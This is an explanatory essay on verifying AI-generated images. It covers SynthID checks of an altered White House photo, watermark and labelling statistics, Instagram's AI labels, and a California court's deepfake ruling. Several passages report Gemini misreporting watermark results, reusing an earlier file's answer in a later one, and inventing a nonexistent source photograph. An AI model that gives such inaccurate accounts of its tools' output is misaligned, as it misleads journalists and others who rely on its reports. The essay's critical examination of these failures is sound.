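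The White House did not dispute the alteration. Kaelan Dorr, its deputy communications director, replied to critics on X that "the memes will continue". A spokesperson told NOTUS that the account often posts memes, but that some pictures of detainees that President Trump had shown reporters "were not digitally altered", which implies that the arrest photograph was. The progressive news site Common Dreams quotes the CNN reporter Daniel Dale saying that the White House had "confirmed" the image was fake. Dale also said that officials had answered his request for comment by pointing to Dorr's post, so the confirmation may have been no more explicit than that.

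The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, observes that the public might never have learned what happened if Noem had not released the original first. An examiner with only the White House version would have had little evidence to work with.

### Three answers from Gemini

Google's AI tools add a watermark called SynthID to the images, video and audio they produce. In January, most people who wanted to check for it had to go through Gemini, Google's chatbot. Google's *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* told them to upload the image and ask. The Intercept uploaded three files: the picture saved from the White House post, a cropped and re-encoded copy of it, and Noem's version. The copy tested Google's claim that the watermark survives such changes.

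The Intercept's *Google's AI Detection Tool Can't Decide* records what followed:

| Check | Did Gemini cite SynthID? | Answer about the White House picture |
|---|---|---|
| First, before publication | Yes | Google's AI had probably generated or modified all or part of it |
| Second, a few hours after publication | No | It was "an authentic photograph" |
| Third, less than an hour later | Yes | Google's AI had not made it, but another company's might have |

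After the first answer, the site published its story and said in the headline that the White House had doctored the photo "With Google AI". The original version, reposted by QOSHE as *White House Doctored Photo With Google AI* (2026), opened by describing SynthID as a system that "confirms" whether someone used Google's tools.

A Google spokesperson then told the reporters that the company could not replicate their result, and asked whether they could. They tried, and got the second answer. Gemini did not mention SynthID, although the reporters had asked for it by name. It also described Levy Armstrong as "stoic", which fits Noem's picture but not the one they had asked about. Without a watermark check, a chatbot can only guess whether a picture is authentic. In an AFP report carried by RNZ (2025), Google's AI mode called a fabricated picture of a former Philippine lawmaker authentic.

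Google asked repeatedly for the exact wording of the first prompt, but the reporters had not kept it. They sent the files and a description of the prompt so that the company could search its logs. Google never explained the discrepancy. On 24 January the site took "Google" out of the headline and added a note about the inconsistent results. The line beneath the headline in the corrected version still attributes the edit to Google's tools.

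The Intercept considers two explanations, either that SynthID found a watermark that wasn't there or that it later missed one that was. A third is that the detector worked and Gemini misreported its result at least once. The word "stoic" suggests that Gemini had confused two files. The first answer also included the claim that someone had used Google's tools to alter the subject's appearance, which a watermark can't show. Gemini probably got that from comparing the White House picture with Noem's.

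A watermark detector should return the same result whenever it receives the same file, so the three conflicting answers show that something went wrong, though nobody outside Google can tell where. Together, the answers do not provide even weak support for Google's involvement.

It is well established that the photograph was altered, but not that Google's tools, or any AI, were used. A skilled retoucher could have added the tears with ordinary software. For some purposes, the method doesn't matter. Jeffrey Lichtman, a defence lawyer, told The Intercept that he would try to use the picture as evidence of a political prosecution. That argument would require proof that the White House had posted a falsified picture, but not of which program was used.

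### How a watermark check differs from a classifier's guess

Unlike a classifier, a watermark detector looks for a specific pattern that a generator added on purpose. In a simplified scheme, suppose a generator divides each picture into 100 patches and follows a secret list to make each one slightly lighter or darker. In an unmarked photograph, each patch has an even chance of matching the list, so about 50 will match. If the detector requires at least 80 matches, and the patches are independent, it will flag an unmarked photograph by chance less than one time in a billion.

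Suppose someone compresses a marked picture so that each patch has an 85% chance of still matching. The detector will find the watermark about 93% of the time. If heavier damage reduces that chance to 70%, the detector will find it only about 2% of the time.

SynthID is more complicated than this, but damage to a file is also much more likely to hide a watermark than to create one. Compression can, by contrast, raise a classifier's score for a real photograph. A detected watermark is therefore normally much stronger evidence than a classifier score of 97%. The one-in-a-billion figure covers only chance matches, not software faults or real photographs that someone has retouched with a tool that adds a watermark.

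### What a watermark and its absence are worth

Google's help page *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* says that a detected watermark means Google's AI created or edited all or part of the file. It says that if no watermark is detected, Google's AI did not create or edit the file, though another company's AI might have. The second claim is too strong, because the page also says that repeated alterations can hide a watermark and that a small edit may not carry a detectable one. Adding tears to one face might be such an edit.

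The following figures are illustrative, not measurements. Suppose 20% of the AI-generated or materially altered pictures in circulation come from tools whose watermark the checker can read, and it finds the watermark in 90% of those. It will then report a watermark in 18% of all AI-generated or altered pictures. Suppose it also reports a watermark in 1 of every 10,000 real pictures.

| Result | AI pictures | Real pictures | Likelihood ratio | Chance of synthetic origin, from a base rate of 25% |
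|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark detected | 18% | 0.01% | 1,800 | 99.8% |
| No watermark detected | 82% | 99.99% | 0.82 | 21% |

On the European scale, a detected watermark would be strong support for the image being AI-generated. A negative result would barely change the picture editor's mind about the underpass photograph, because most AI pictures would also test negative.

A negative result is stronger evidence when the claim is only about one company's tools. If the detector missed 10% of Google's watermarks, a negative result would be about ten times more probable for a picture altered with other software, or not altered at all, than for one altered with Google's tools. The third answer about the White House picture, had it been reliable, would therefore have been useful evidence against Google's involvement but almost no evidence that the picture was real.

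### When the chatbot mixed up its results

In July 2026 Maarten Schenk, a co-founder of the fact-checking site Lead Stories, found a repeatable way to make Gemini give wrong answers about SynthID. He describes it in *Warning*, an article that began with a fact-check in which Gemini first reported a watermark in a video but none in later chats.

Schenk generated a picture of a confused robot with Gemini and photographed a confused fact-checker with his phone. He also made a short video of each, then opened four chats. In two he uploaded the real item first and asked whether it had a SynthID watermark, then uploaded the AI item and asked again. In the other two he reversed the order. In all four chats, Gemini gave the same answer for the second item as for the first. It therefore missed the watermark in AI items uploaded second and reported one in real items uploaded second.

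After every question, Gemini briefly displayed a message that it was connecting to a verification tool, so a user had no reason to suspect that the second answer was about the first file. Colleagues reproduced the fault with other material, even when one file was a picture and the other a video. Schenk advised starting a new chat for each item. On 16 July Google told Lead Stories that it had released a fix worldwide, and the site's tests appeared to confirm that the fix worked.

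This fault alone cannot explain The Intercept's first result, because Gemini distinguished the two copies of the White House picture from Noem's. But it shows that the chatbot could give a false answer about a watermark even when the detector was working. Anyone who repeated the question in the same chat would have received the same wrong answer and taken it for confirmation.

Even a small rate of such errors would greatly weaken a positive result. If a chatbot wrongly reported a watermark for 1% of unmarked files, and the other illustrative figures stayed the same, the likelihood ratio for a reported watermark would fall from 1,800 to about 19. An initial 25% chance that the picture is synthetic would then rise to 86% instead of 99.8%.

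A chatbot can also add false details to a correct result. In *Google Launches New Website to Detect AI Fakes*, Novak (2026) describes uploading a Gemini-generated picture of Donald Trump, the Texas attorney general Ken Paxton and the McDonald's mascot Grimace on a golf course. Gemini correctly answered that AI had generated or edited the picture, but added that someone had inserted Grimace into a real photograph of the two men, taken in Florida in March 2024. Novak found no such photograph, and when he asked Gemini for it, Gemini offered a link to a picture of the two men shaking hands. An editor who trusted the whole answer would have reported the generated scene as a real meeting with a mascot added.

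### Where the watermark worked

In the same month as Schenk's test, SynthID helped expose a fake picture of Senator Mitch McConnell in a hospital bed, covered in tubes, that had spread on Reddit and X. McConnell had gone into hospital after an emergency call on 14 June and had hardly appeared in public since. According to eWeek's *Google SynthID Helped Expose a Viral McConnell Deepfake* (2026), the fact-checking site Snopes found a SynthID watermark in the picture on 8 July and concluded that it was AI-generated.

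The hospital stay was real, so readers could not dismiss the picture on context alone. The watermark gave Snopes positive evidence that it was fake. TNW's *Google's SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* points out that the watermark had survived repeated screenshots. It was not quite the first such success, since The Intercept had mentioned in January that SynthID helped to expose a fake picture of the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, under arrest.

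OpenAI began adding SynthID to its images in May 2026, and in September Full Fact's *AI image of Shabana Mahmood wearing keffiyeh headscarf circulating online* (2026) used the watermark to trace a picture of the British home secretary to OpenAI's tools. However, not every checker can read every company's version of the watermark. In a small test for eWeek, Gemini recognised a cropped Google image but missed one from ChatGPT. OpenAI's checker recognised an original ChatGPT image but missed a screenshot of it, and also missed images from Gemini. At that time, a careful user needed both tools, and even the right one might have missed a screenshot.

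Google has since reduced this problem with a standalone public website for checking files, so users no longer have to rely on a chatbot to relay the result. Kohli (2026) announced the site on 7 October in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*. Simons (2026) reports in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* that it can read watermarks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean company Kakao, with Apple to follow. Other companies, including Anthropic, remain outside the scheme, and Meta has its own detection software.

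Novak tried the website on a picture made with Grok, whose developer was not one of the partners. The site found no watermark and reported that a partner's AI was "unlikely" to have made the picture. The result also noted that the picture could have come from a tool outside the partnership, or from a partner's tool before that company adopted SynthID. This wording is better than "not AI" because it limits the conclusion to the companies whose watermarks the site can read.

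### Real photographs with a reported watermark

Simons writes that a SynthID watermark "almost guarantees" that AI generated a file. Two weeks later, Full Fact (2026) reported an apparent exception. Google's detector had classified five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them said they were not. Google updated the detector after the investigation.

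The five cases make the illustrative error rate of 1 in 10,000 look optimistic, because at that rate someone would have to check about 50,000 real pictures to expect five false detections. Calculating the actual rate would require knowing how many real pictures were checked.

A detector could flag a picture whose owner sincerely denies using AI for two reasons. It could report a watermark that isn't there, which is a false positive. Or the watermark could be real because an assistant or an app used an AI tool to brighten the picture or tidy its background. "Made or edited" would then be literally true, but a reader could easily take it to mean that the event never happened. The woman who sent in the underpass photograph could face the same accusation if her noise-removal app had added a watermark.

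A detected watermark therefore shows, at most, that a particular company's tool processed the file. An editor can't tell from it whether the scene was generated or a real photograph was materially altered or lightly retouched. That requires the original file or another picture of the scene, which Noem's post provided in January. A politician who denies using AI should be able to supply the original, and comparing it with the published image would show what, if anything, had changed.

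### Keeping a record that others can check

The detector can be wrong, the chatbot can misreport its result, and the user can lose the information needed to tell which error occurred. The Intercept kept the files and screenshots of the answers but not the prompt, so neither its reporters nor Google could repeat the first check exactly. Lead Stories published its test files, its question and archived copies of the chats, so anyone could try to reproduce the fault.

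A newsroom can keep the following for every check it intends to publish:

| What to keep | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The exact file and where it came from | A screenshot or a re-saved copy may have lost its watermark |
| The tool, and its version if shown | Google's and OpenAI's checkers gave different results for the same company's images |
| The date and time | Google changed Gemini in July and its detector in October |
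| The full prompt and the full answer | The Intercept could not supply its first prompt, and its second answer did not mention SynthID |
| A repeat run in a new chat | In July, repeating the question in the same chat could reproduce the error |

It also helps to calculate a hash of the file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file at all. Another newsroom or Google can then use the hash to confirm that it is testing the same file.

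A repeat run is more informative if the journalist also tests two files of known origin: an image fresh from the generator, which should have a watermark, and a photo fresh from a camera, which should not. If either result is wrong, the result for the disputed picture is too unreliable to publish. Each file needs a separate chat. Google limits Gemini users to about ten image checks in 24 hours, and checking all three files twice would use six.

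After its third answer, The Intercept could have written:

The White House posted a photograph of Nekima Levy Armstrong's arrest that had been altered to show her crying. An earlier version posted by the Homeland Security Secretary shows her composed. Her lawyer, who was there, says she was not crying, and the White House has not disputed that the photograph was altered. On 22 January we asked Gemini three times whether the altered picture had Google's watermark. The first answer was that it did, the second was that the picture was authentic, with no mention of the watermark, and the third was that it had no watermark. We do not know whether the person who altered the picture used Google's tools, or AI at all.

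The first three sentences do not depend on Gemini. If Google later found the cause of the discrepancy, the site would have to revise its account of the watermark but not its main finding.

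## Instagram's AI labels and the cost of each kind of error

Instagram has room for only a few words beside a post, whereas a newsroom can explain an uncertain result in a paragraph and correct it later. Over 29 days in October 2024, users saw Instagram's AI label on more than 330 million items, according to *Labeling AI Content* (2025) by Meta, Instagram's owner. If 1% of those labels were wrong, they misdescribed more than 3.3 million items. Meta made such errors more serious on 2 December 2026, when it announced that it would stop recommending realistic AI-generated posts that lack a label.

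### How a post gets a label

A user can declare that AI made a post, and Meta can add a label automatically when someone makes content with its AI tools. According to Meta's help page on AI content, the company's systems also check files for signals left by other companies' software, such as metadata recording the use of an AI tool. "AI info" appears on the post if the signal shows that AI created the content, but if it shows only that AI modified the content, the information goes in the post's options menu, where few viewers will look. Even changing a picture's size or colour with an AI tool can leave a signal.

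According to the page, images may also get a label if Meta's systems "detect" that AI generated them, but the page does not explain whether a classifier examines the pixels. This matters to anyone disputing a label, because a classifier can be wrong about whether anyone used AI at all. Metadata is good evidence that someone used a particular tool but poor evidence of how much the picture changed.

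Until December, Meta required users to disclose realistic AI video and audio but not images. Sunnetci (2026) reports in *Instagram to stop recommending realistic AI-generated posts without labels* that the rule now also covers photorealistic images, but not minor AI edits or obvious cartoons. When Instagram detects an undisclosed AI post, it notifies the creator and stops recommending the post until the creator adds a label or wins an appeal. Instagram can also restrict accounts that repeatedly break the rule. Adding a label doesn't itself reduce a post's reach. The app now also warns users before they publish a file that contains an AI signal, which lets them question the label before anyone else sees it.

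### From "Made with AI" to "AI info"

Meta introduced its first label, "Made with AI", in May 2024, and photographers were complaining about it by the end of the month. One had used Photoshop to alter a speck of dust in a picture of Istanbul's Galata Tower, according to PetaPixel's *Instagram Photos Are Being Labeled ‘Made With AI’ When They’re Not* (2024). Another, Eric Paré, makes pictures by moving lights during a long exposure. Instagram labelled his photographs from the Bolivian salt flats even though he had also posted a picture of the back of his camera showing the shot. PetaPixel's *Instagram’s ‘Made With AI’ Tag is Inaccurate, Misleading, and Needs to Go* (2024) argues that the label damaged photographers' reputations by suggesting they had used a generator such as Midjourney.

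In the Galata Tower case, Instagram may have been right that the photographer used an AI tool, but the wording of its label was misleading because most people would take "Made with AI" to mean that AI generated the scene. A more accurate detector would have produced the same label.

Lawler reported in *Instagram's 'Made with AI' label swapped out for 'AI info'* that Meta replaced the phrase "Made with AI" with "AI info" in July 2024. In September it announced another change, for real photographs adjusted with AI features in Photoshop or Lightroom, according to PetaPixel's *Instagram is Changing How It Labels AI Content, Again* (2024).

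The "AI info" label avoids being false by being vague, and viewers have to tap it to learn more. In October 2024, Instagram users saw the label more than 1 trillion times and clicked on it or took a similar action about 60 million times, or roughly once in every 17,000 views. Almost everything viewers learn from a label therefore has to be in the words on the post.

### Errors reported in 2026

In September 2026 The Verge, a technology news site, reported that Instagram was misapplying its AI labels again. According to gen-ai.news' summary of that report, *Instagram’s AI detection is a mess (again)* (2026), users found labels on pictures they had edited with ordinary tools, while AI-generated pictures had none. Several users blamed the background remover in Canva, a design program. The complaints show that both kinds of error occur, but not how often or why, although gen-ai.news suggests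 that Meta's system may be reacting to metadata or to traces of processing.

Removing a background is also hard to classify. It is light retouching in a photo of a shoe for sale, but it could be a material alteration in a photo of a protester, because it might remove the line of police behind them. The software could leave the same signal in both files, so Instagram could not tell them apart from the signal alone.

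The best-documented failure involves Meta's own watermark, Content Seal. In July 2026 Meta released an image generator, Muse Image, and previewed a website for checking whether a picture came from it. Reuters generated 40 images with Muse Image and ran them through the checker, which recognised every original. After Reuters cropped the images to about a third to a half of their original size, the checker missed 55% of them, according to the agency's report, carried by GDN Online. Meta had claimed that the watermark would survive cropping. Meta responded that the tool was still a preview and that "heavy cropping" could remove the signal, according to The News International's *Meta AI detector fails to spot its own cropped images* (2026).

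With only 40 images, the true miss rate for such crops could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 70%. Even so, a negative result is much weaker evidence that a picture came from another source if the picture has been cropped. If the checker misses 55% of cropped Muse images and never reports a watermark in other pictures, a negative result is only about 1.8 times as likely for a picture from another source as for a cropped Muse image. It is at least 11 times as likely for a picture from another source as for an uncropped Muse image, even allowing for the small sample.

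Reuters tested the public checker, which may work differently from the system that labels Instagram posts. The published figures also cover only AI images, so they do not measure how often the checker flags real photographs.

Labels can work well when generators mark their output and platforms read the marks. In March 2026 Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, found that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube correctly labelled all the images and videos it tested from OpenAI's models. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media* (2026) describes the audit and reports that significant gaps remained elsewhere.

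### When labelling is worth the risk

A platform that knows how likely a post is to be synthetic still has to decide whether to label it. Let *p* be that probability, *F* the cost of labelling a real post, and *M* the cost of leaving a synthetic post unlabelled. If the platform adds a label, the chance that it has labelled a real post is 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *F*. If it adds no label, the expected cost is *p* × *M*. Labelling is the better choice when

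(1 − *p*) × *F* < *p* × *M*

Adding *p* × *F* to both sides gives *F* < *p* × (*F* + *M*), and dividing by *F* + *M* gives the threshold:

**p > F / (F + M)**

This is the rule for rejecting a recording that was given in the discussion of likelihood ratios, restated for a probability. The threshold depends only on the ratio between the harm from a false label and the harm from an unlabelled fake. During a flood, a false label on a real rescue picture and an unlabelled fake both do more harm than usual, but if both harms rise tenfold, the threshold stays the same.

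The rule also applies to removing a post or penalising an account, but *F* becomes the harm the action does when the post is real, and *M* the harm it would prevent when the post is synthetic. The values of *F* and *M* below are illustrative. The last two columns show the minimum likelihood ratio the evidence would need at two base rates.

| Action | *F* | *M* | Probability needed | Ratio needed, 25% base rate | Ratio needed, 1% base rate |
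|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild notice | 1 | 2 | 33% | 1.5 | 50 |
| Removal of the post | 20 | 5 | 80% | 12 | 396 |
| Account penalty | 95 | 5 | 95% | 57 | 1,881 |

A mistaken AI notice leaves a real photograph online for people to judge, while mistaken removal takes a record of an event away from everyone. An account penalty also affects posts that nobody has questioned. Since August, Instagram has required a label on accounts that present an AI-generated person. MediaPost's *Instagram Limits Reach For Creator Profiles Without 'AI-Generated' Label* reports that such accounts become "non-recommendable" if they lack the label, which also makes it harder for them to earn money from their posts.

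Suppose the woman posts her underpass photograph on Instagram and a detector scores it at 97%. If Instagram treated that score as the probability that the photograph is synthetic, it would exceed all three thresholds, and she could lose both the photograph and her account's reach. But if the detector performs like FaceOnLive in the Dublin test, its verdict has a likelihood ratio of only 8.75. At a base rate of 25%, the photograph has a 74% chance of being synthetic, which is high enough for the notice but not for the removal or the penalty. At a base rate of 1%, the chance is 8%, which is too low for any of the three.

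Instagram's new measure is more severe than a notice but less severe than removal, because the app stops recommending the post but followers can still see it. The threshold for applying it should therefore be between the thresholds for a notice and for removal.

A penalty that requires several detections can still fall on honest people who post often, because false flags accumulate. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of real photographs and a platform restricts any account after three flags in a year, an honest photographer who posts 300 pictures a year has about a 58% chance of being restricted, assuming the errors are independent. They probably aren't. If the photographer's phone or editing software caused the first false flag, it is likely to cause more, so the third flag adds little evidence of dishonesty. A platform should therefore check whether the flags have a common cause before it counts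 them as separate violations.

### What the words should claim

A label should claim no more than the evidence behind it supports:

| Wording | What it tells viewers | Suitable evidence |
|---|---|---|
| "Made with AI" | AI generated the scene | The creator's disclosure, or a reliable signal that a generator made the whole image |
| "Edited with AI" | AI changed a recording | A signal from editing software, ideally with a description of the change |
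| "May contain AI" | The platform suspects AI but has not confirmed it | A calibrated detector result above the threshold for a notice |

"Edited with AI" is accurate for the Galata Tower photograph, but viewers could still suspect that the tower was fake. "Small area retouched with AI" would prevent that if the file recorded the size of the edit. If it didn't, Meta's current practice of putting labels for edits in the menu protects the photographer but also hides material alterations.

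The label "May contain AI" accurately conveys uncertainty but could be true of almost any post. It would be more useful with a reason, such as "Automated check suggests AI; not confirmed". The reason has to appear on the post itself because so few people open the details.

An AI label also doesn't show whether a post is misleading. In 2023 a Facebook user posted a clip of Joe Biden exchanging "I Voted" stickers with his granddaughter, edited to repeat one moment so that his behaviour seemed inappropriate. The case went to the Oversight Board, a body of experts that makes binding decisions on individual posts and recommendations to Meta. The Board agreed that the clip did not break Meta's rule on manipulated media, because nobody had used AI to alter it. According to Meta's account of the case, the Board recommended in February 2024 that Meta label misleading AI-altered media instead of removing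 it, which fits the higher threshold for removal. But the looped clip could have deceived viewers as easily as an AI edit, and an accurate AI label would not have warned them.

### Human review and appeals

Human reviewers could not check every label. At the Dublin examiner's pace of 43 seconds an image, checking the 330 million items from October 2024 would have taken about 3.9 million hours, or the full-time work of about 24,000 people for those 29 days. Many of the items were videos, which take longer. Reviewers would also have needed to check unlabelled posts for fakes that Instagram had missed.

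Reviewing appeals is much more practical. If the owners of 1% of those items had appealed and each appeal had taken five minutes, about 1,700 full-time reviewers could have handled them.

Under the decision rule, human review is more valuable for account penalties than for mild notices. At the threshold for the mild notice, a perfect reviewer could reduce the expected loss by at most 0.67 units. At the threshold for the account penalty, the reduction could be 4.75 units, about seven times as much. A platform with few reviewers should therefore have them check every account penalty and leave most mild notices to software. The reviewers also need to be good at recognizing AI-generated content. The judges and lawyers in the Florida State experiment did no better than chance on still images, so reviewers with similar skills would delay decisions without making them more accurate.

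Instagram acknowledges that its systems "may not always get this right" and offers creators a review, according to *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling* (Hutchinson, 2026). Hutchinson expects the stricter enforcement to produce more false positives. *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that under the new rules, a creator can make a post eligible for recommendations again by either requesting a review or declaring that AI made the post. The declaration may be quicker. The woman with the underpass photograph could get her audience back by falsely declaring that AI made it, while an appeal might succeed only after interest in the flood had passed. If enough people made such false declarations, even labels based on users' own statements would become less reliable.

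In a fair appeal, Instagram would first tell her what triggered the decision. If metadata from her noise-removal app triggered it, she could explain the edit. If a classifier did, she could send the original file and the frames on either side of it. The reviewer should record an opinion before seeing the detector's score, as the Dublin examiner did, and Instagram should suspend the penalty until the review is finished.

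In the EU, the Digital Services Act gives users some of these protections. A platform that restricts a post's visibility for breaking its rules must give reasons and disclose any use of automation in the decision. The user has at least six months to file a free complaint, and the platform may not decide the complaint by automated means alone. The user can also take the dispute to a certified independent body. These rights cover removal and probably the loss of recommendations, but they may not cover a label that leaves a post's reach unchanged.

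### What EU law requires of labels

The EU's AI Act defines a deepfake as AI-generated or manipulated image, audio or video content that resembles existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. Since August 2026, the Act has required the person or organisation that uses the AI system, such as an advertising agency, to disclose deepfakes. The duty does not fall on the platform that hosts them, and it exempts personal, non-professional use, such as a teenager making a deepfake for friends. Instagram's rule is broader because it covers personal use too.

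Companies that provide generators have a separate duty to mark their output in a machine-detectable form. Tools that only assist with standard editing, or that do not substantially alter the material, are exempt. This exemption resembles the line between light retouching and material alteration, and would probably cover removing a speck of dust. The European Commission's 2026 code of practice sets out ways to meet both duties, but signing it is voluntary.

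The Digital Services Act also requires very large platforms to reduce serious risks from their services, and it lists prominent marking of deepfakes as one possible measure. It doesn't set a detector threshold, so Meta still has to decide how much evidence justifies a label.

### Labelling widely or only on strong evidence

Supporters of wide labelling can argue that an unlabelled fake may deceive millions of viewers, while a mild notice on a real post does limited harm. Sarah Barrington, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, made a similar argument about watermarks after the Reuters test, saying in the agency's report, carried by Hiru News, that catching only 90% of cases would still be "a great leap from 0". The Oversight Board wrote in March 2026 that Meta "must do more to address the proliferation of deceptive AI-generated content", according to EMARKETER's *Instagram’s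 optional AI creator tags offer voluntary disclosure amid detection gaps*.

Partial labelling can also make the unlabelled fakes more convincing. Suppose 25% of posts are synthetic and a platform labels 60% of them and no real ones. About 12% of the unlabelled posts are still synthetic, but users who rely on the labels may assume that none are. This is a reason to label more posts, or at least to tell users that the absence of a label doesn't prove a post is real.

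One reason to require strong evidence is that a false label harms more people than the photographer. A label on a real picture of an air strike would add to the liar's dividend by helping people deny the strike. Frequent labels on trivial edits could also lead people to ignore the label when it matters. The calculation for a single post leaves out this effect on other labels, so the 33% threshold for a mild notice is probably too low for a platform that makes millions of such decisions.

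gen-ai.news goes further and argues that false labels and missed fakes together leave Instagram worse off than if it had no labels. That is possible but unproven, since it depends on error rates that the complaints cannot supply. Labels with some errors can still be useful if synthetic posts are much more likely to get them than real ones.

Creators' disclosures and reliable signals from generators justify wide labelling, provided the label's wording matches what the signal shows. A classifier's score alone is a much weaker basis for a visible label on a news photograph. If the only evidence that the underpass photograph is AI-generated is its 97% score, Instagram should ask the woman for the original before adding a label.

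## Mendones v. Cushman and Wakefield: fabricated testimony identified by a judge

Unlike Instagram, which can only ask a user for an original file, a court can order someone to explain a file under oath. Judge Victoria Kolakowski of the Superior Court of California in Alameda County gave such an order in 2025, in a housing dispute between Ariel and Maridol Mendones and the property company Cushman & Wakefield. On 9 September she dismissed the case after finding that two videos of a witness were deepfakes. Michael Berman, in a commentary for the electronic-evidence organisation EDRM, and the blog eDiscovery Today quote her ruling at length. Neither mentions a detector score, and the quoted findings rest on what the judge saw and heard, on metadata and on the plaintiffs' answers.

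### Nine suspect exhibits

In March 2025 the plaintiffs, who had no lawyer, asked for summary judgment, which allows a judge to decide a case without a trial when no important fact is in genuine dispute. They supported the request with videos, photographs and screenshots of messages. Judge Kolakowski suspected that someone had used generative AI to create or alter nine of these exhibits. Her suspicion grew at a hearing on 12 June, when Maridol Mendones said that some witnesses shown in the nine exhibits had died or that she could not contact them. On 11 July the judge ordered the plaintiffs to answer questions under oath and to explain why she should not end the case.

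| Exhibits | What they supposedly showed | Finding | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6A, 6C | A witness, Geri Haas, speaking on video | AI-generated | Faults in speech and movement, and differences from a genuine recording of Haas |
| 7 | A man in front of a Ring doorbell camera | Materially altered | The man is in colour and the background is in black and white |
| 35, 40 | An Instagram chat and a "Zoom iPhone group chat" | AI-generated, or at least materially altered | Both have the same menu bar, and the lettering in exhibit 40 is irregular |
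| 3, 6B, 21, 27 | Various, including another video | Undecided | The court could not afford to investigate |

### Comparing the videos with a real recording

The plaintiffs had also submitted exhibit 36, which the judge accepted as a recording of Haas in a real-life interaction. She compared the accent, pauses, word choice, gestures and expressions in the three videos and concluded that the person in exhibits 6A and 6C was not the person in exhibit 36. The mouth movements also did not match the words, and the footage looped. Landymore's *Judge Horrified as Lawyers Submit Evidence in Court That Was Faked* (the plaintiffs were not lawyers) describes a fuzzy face that barely moved except for the lips, and a jarring cut after which the same movements began again.

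The comparison and the visible faults support different claims. A different accent is good evidence that the speaker is not Haas, but an actor playing Haas might also have one. Looping and poor lip movements suggest that someone manufactured the video, although an ordinary editing program can repeat a clip or put new sound over it. AI generation would explain both the faults and the differences.

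Some of the differences are weaker evidence than others. A nervous person reading a prepared statement may speak in a monotone and pause in odd places, and participants in the Florida State experiment, who included judges, too readily dismissed genuine videos as synthetic. Accent and repeated movements are stronger evidence, because accent usually changes much less between recordings and a nervous witness does not repeat a sequence of movements exactly. The judge also had an unusually good reference recording in exhibit 36. The plaintiffs had submitted it themselves, so they had little basis for claiming that it misrepresented Haas.

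The most direct check would have been to ask Haas. Neither Berman nor eDiscovery Today mentions any testimony from Haas about the videos.

### What the phone metadata could show

In her sworn answers, Maridol Mendones said that videos 6A to 6D all involved AI, and she blamed Haas for supplying the testimonial. According to the metadata of exhibit 6A, an iPhone 6 Plus running iOS 12.5.5 had recorded it with the rear camera. Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features, arrived only with iOS 18, and the oldest iPhone that can run it is the 15 Pro. Judge Kolakowski therefore did not believe her explanation for the robotic figure.

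This argument rules out only the possibility that Apple's own features altered the video on that phone. An old phone can store a file that someone made on a computer, and its owner can use an AI service through a website. The phone's lack of Apple Intelligence is therefore almost no evidence about whether AI generated the video.

If accurate, the metadata would even help the plaintiffs. It would mean that the rear camera recorded exhibit 6A, so either a person was in front of the phone or someone had pointed it at a screen. If the metadata is false, the model of the phone doesn't matter, but the plaintiffs have to explain how false information got into their file. Kolakowski also suspected that someone with editing access had added information later, because the metadata contained unusual entries such as a copyright claim. A copyright notice alone is weak evidence of this, since cameras and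 editing programs can add one in ordinary use.

Kolakowski began her argument with "Assuming the veracity of the metadata", so she was testing the plaintiffs' explanation against their own file, which is a reasonable way to test credibility. Berman compares her argument to *Rossbach v. Montefiore*, in which a defence expert showed that the plaintiff's iPhone 5 could not have displayed an emoji in a message supposedly shown on its screen. But the phone's limits in *Rossbach* showed that the exhibit itself was false, whereas a phone's limits in *Mendones* counted only against an explanation of the exhibit.

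### How much each kind of evidence contributed

| Kind of evidence | Examples | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Looping, lip movements, the comparison with exhibit 36, the man in colour | Prompted the inquiry and did most to show that the exhibits were false |
| Provenance | Unreachable witnesses, unusual metadata | Added suspicion but did not establish where any file came from |
| Credibility | The sworn statement about AI, the blame placed on Haas, the claim that exhibits 35 and 40 came from different apps | Confirmed that AI was involved and undermined the innocent explanations |

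The sworn statement is the best evidence that someone used AI on the videos, because a plaintiff who has offered a video as real testimony has little reason to say it involved AI unless it did. But "AI was used" could describe noise reduction as well as a generated witness, so the judge still needed the visible faults and the comparison to conclude that Haas had not spoken those words.

She does not seem to have treated the statement as sufficient by itself, since it covered exhibit 6B, which she left undecided. It also covered exhibit 6D, which was not among the nine she had listed. She had expressed doubts about other submissions without naming them, and 6D may have been one of those. AI may also have only retouched it, or it may have been a fake that looked real enough to escape her suspicion.

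### The request for reconsideration

The plaintiffs contested the judge's tentative ruling but did not attend the hearing on 9 September, so she confirmed the ruling. They later asked her to reconsider, arguing that she had failed to prove that AI had created the video. She denied the request on 6 November, Landymore reports.

*When Deepfakes Enter the Courtroom* (2025), a summary by the law firm DDG, explains that Kolakowski relied on section 128.7 of California's Code of Civil Procedure. Under that section, people who file papers with a court certify that their claims have evidentiary support. A statement that Haas never made provides no such support, whether an AI system, an actor or a conventional video editor produced it. The plaintiffs' argument was weaker because the penalty did not depend on which tool someone used, and they needed to show that Haas had made the statement.

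The plaintiffs had a better point about the word "deepfake", because it is rarely possible to tell from a video's appearance what software made it. But Maridol Mendones had weakened that point by declaring that the videos involved AI. Judge Kolakowski was more cautious about the chat screenshots, writing that they were AI products "or, at least, were materially altered". That finding would still be correct if someone had changed the names and messages in an ordinary image editor.

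### Ruling without deciding every exhibit

Kolakowski remained suspicious of the other four exhibits but wrote that the court did not have "the time, funding, or technical expertise" to determine whether they were authentic. She could rule anyway because the plaintiffs had submitted two deepfake videos, which justified a severe penalty even if the other four exhibits were genuine.

The uncertainty influenced her choice of penalty. She thought a fine would be inadequate and a referral for criminal prosecution would be "simultaneously too severe and not sufficiently remedial". She also considered excluding the false evidence and letting the case continue, but she or the defendants might then have missed other fakes. She therefore dismissed the case with prejudice, which prevents the plaintiffs from bringing the same claim again.

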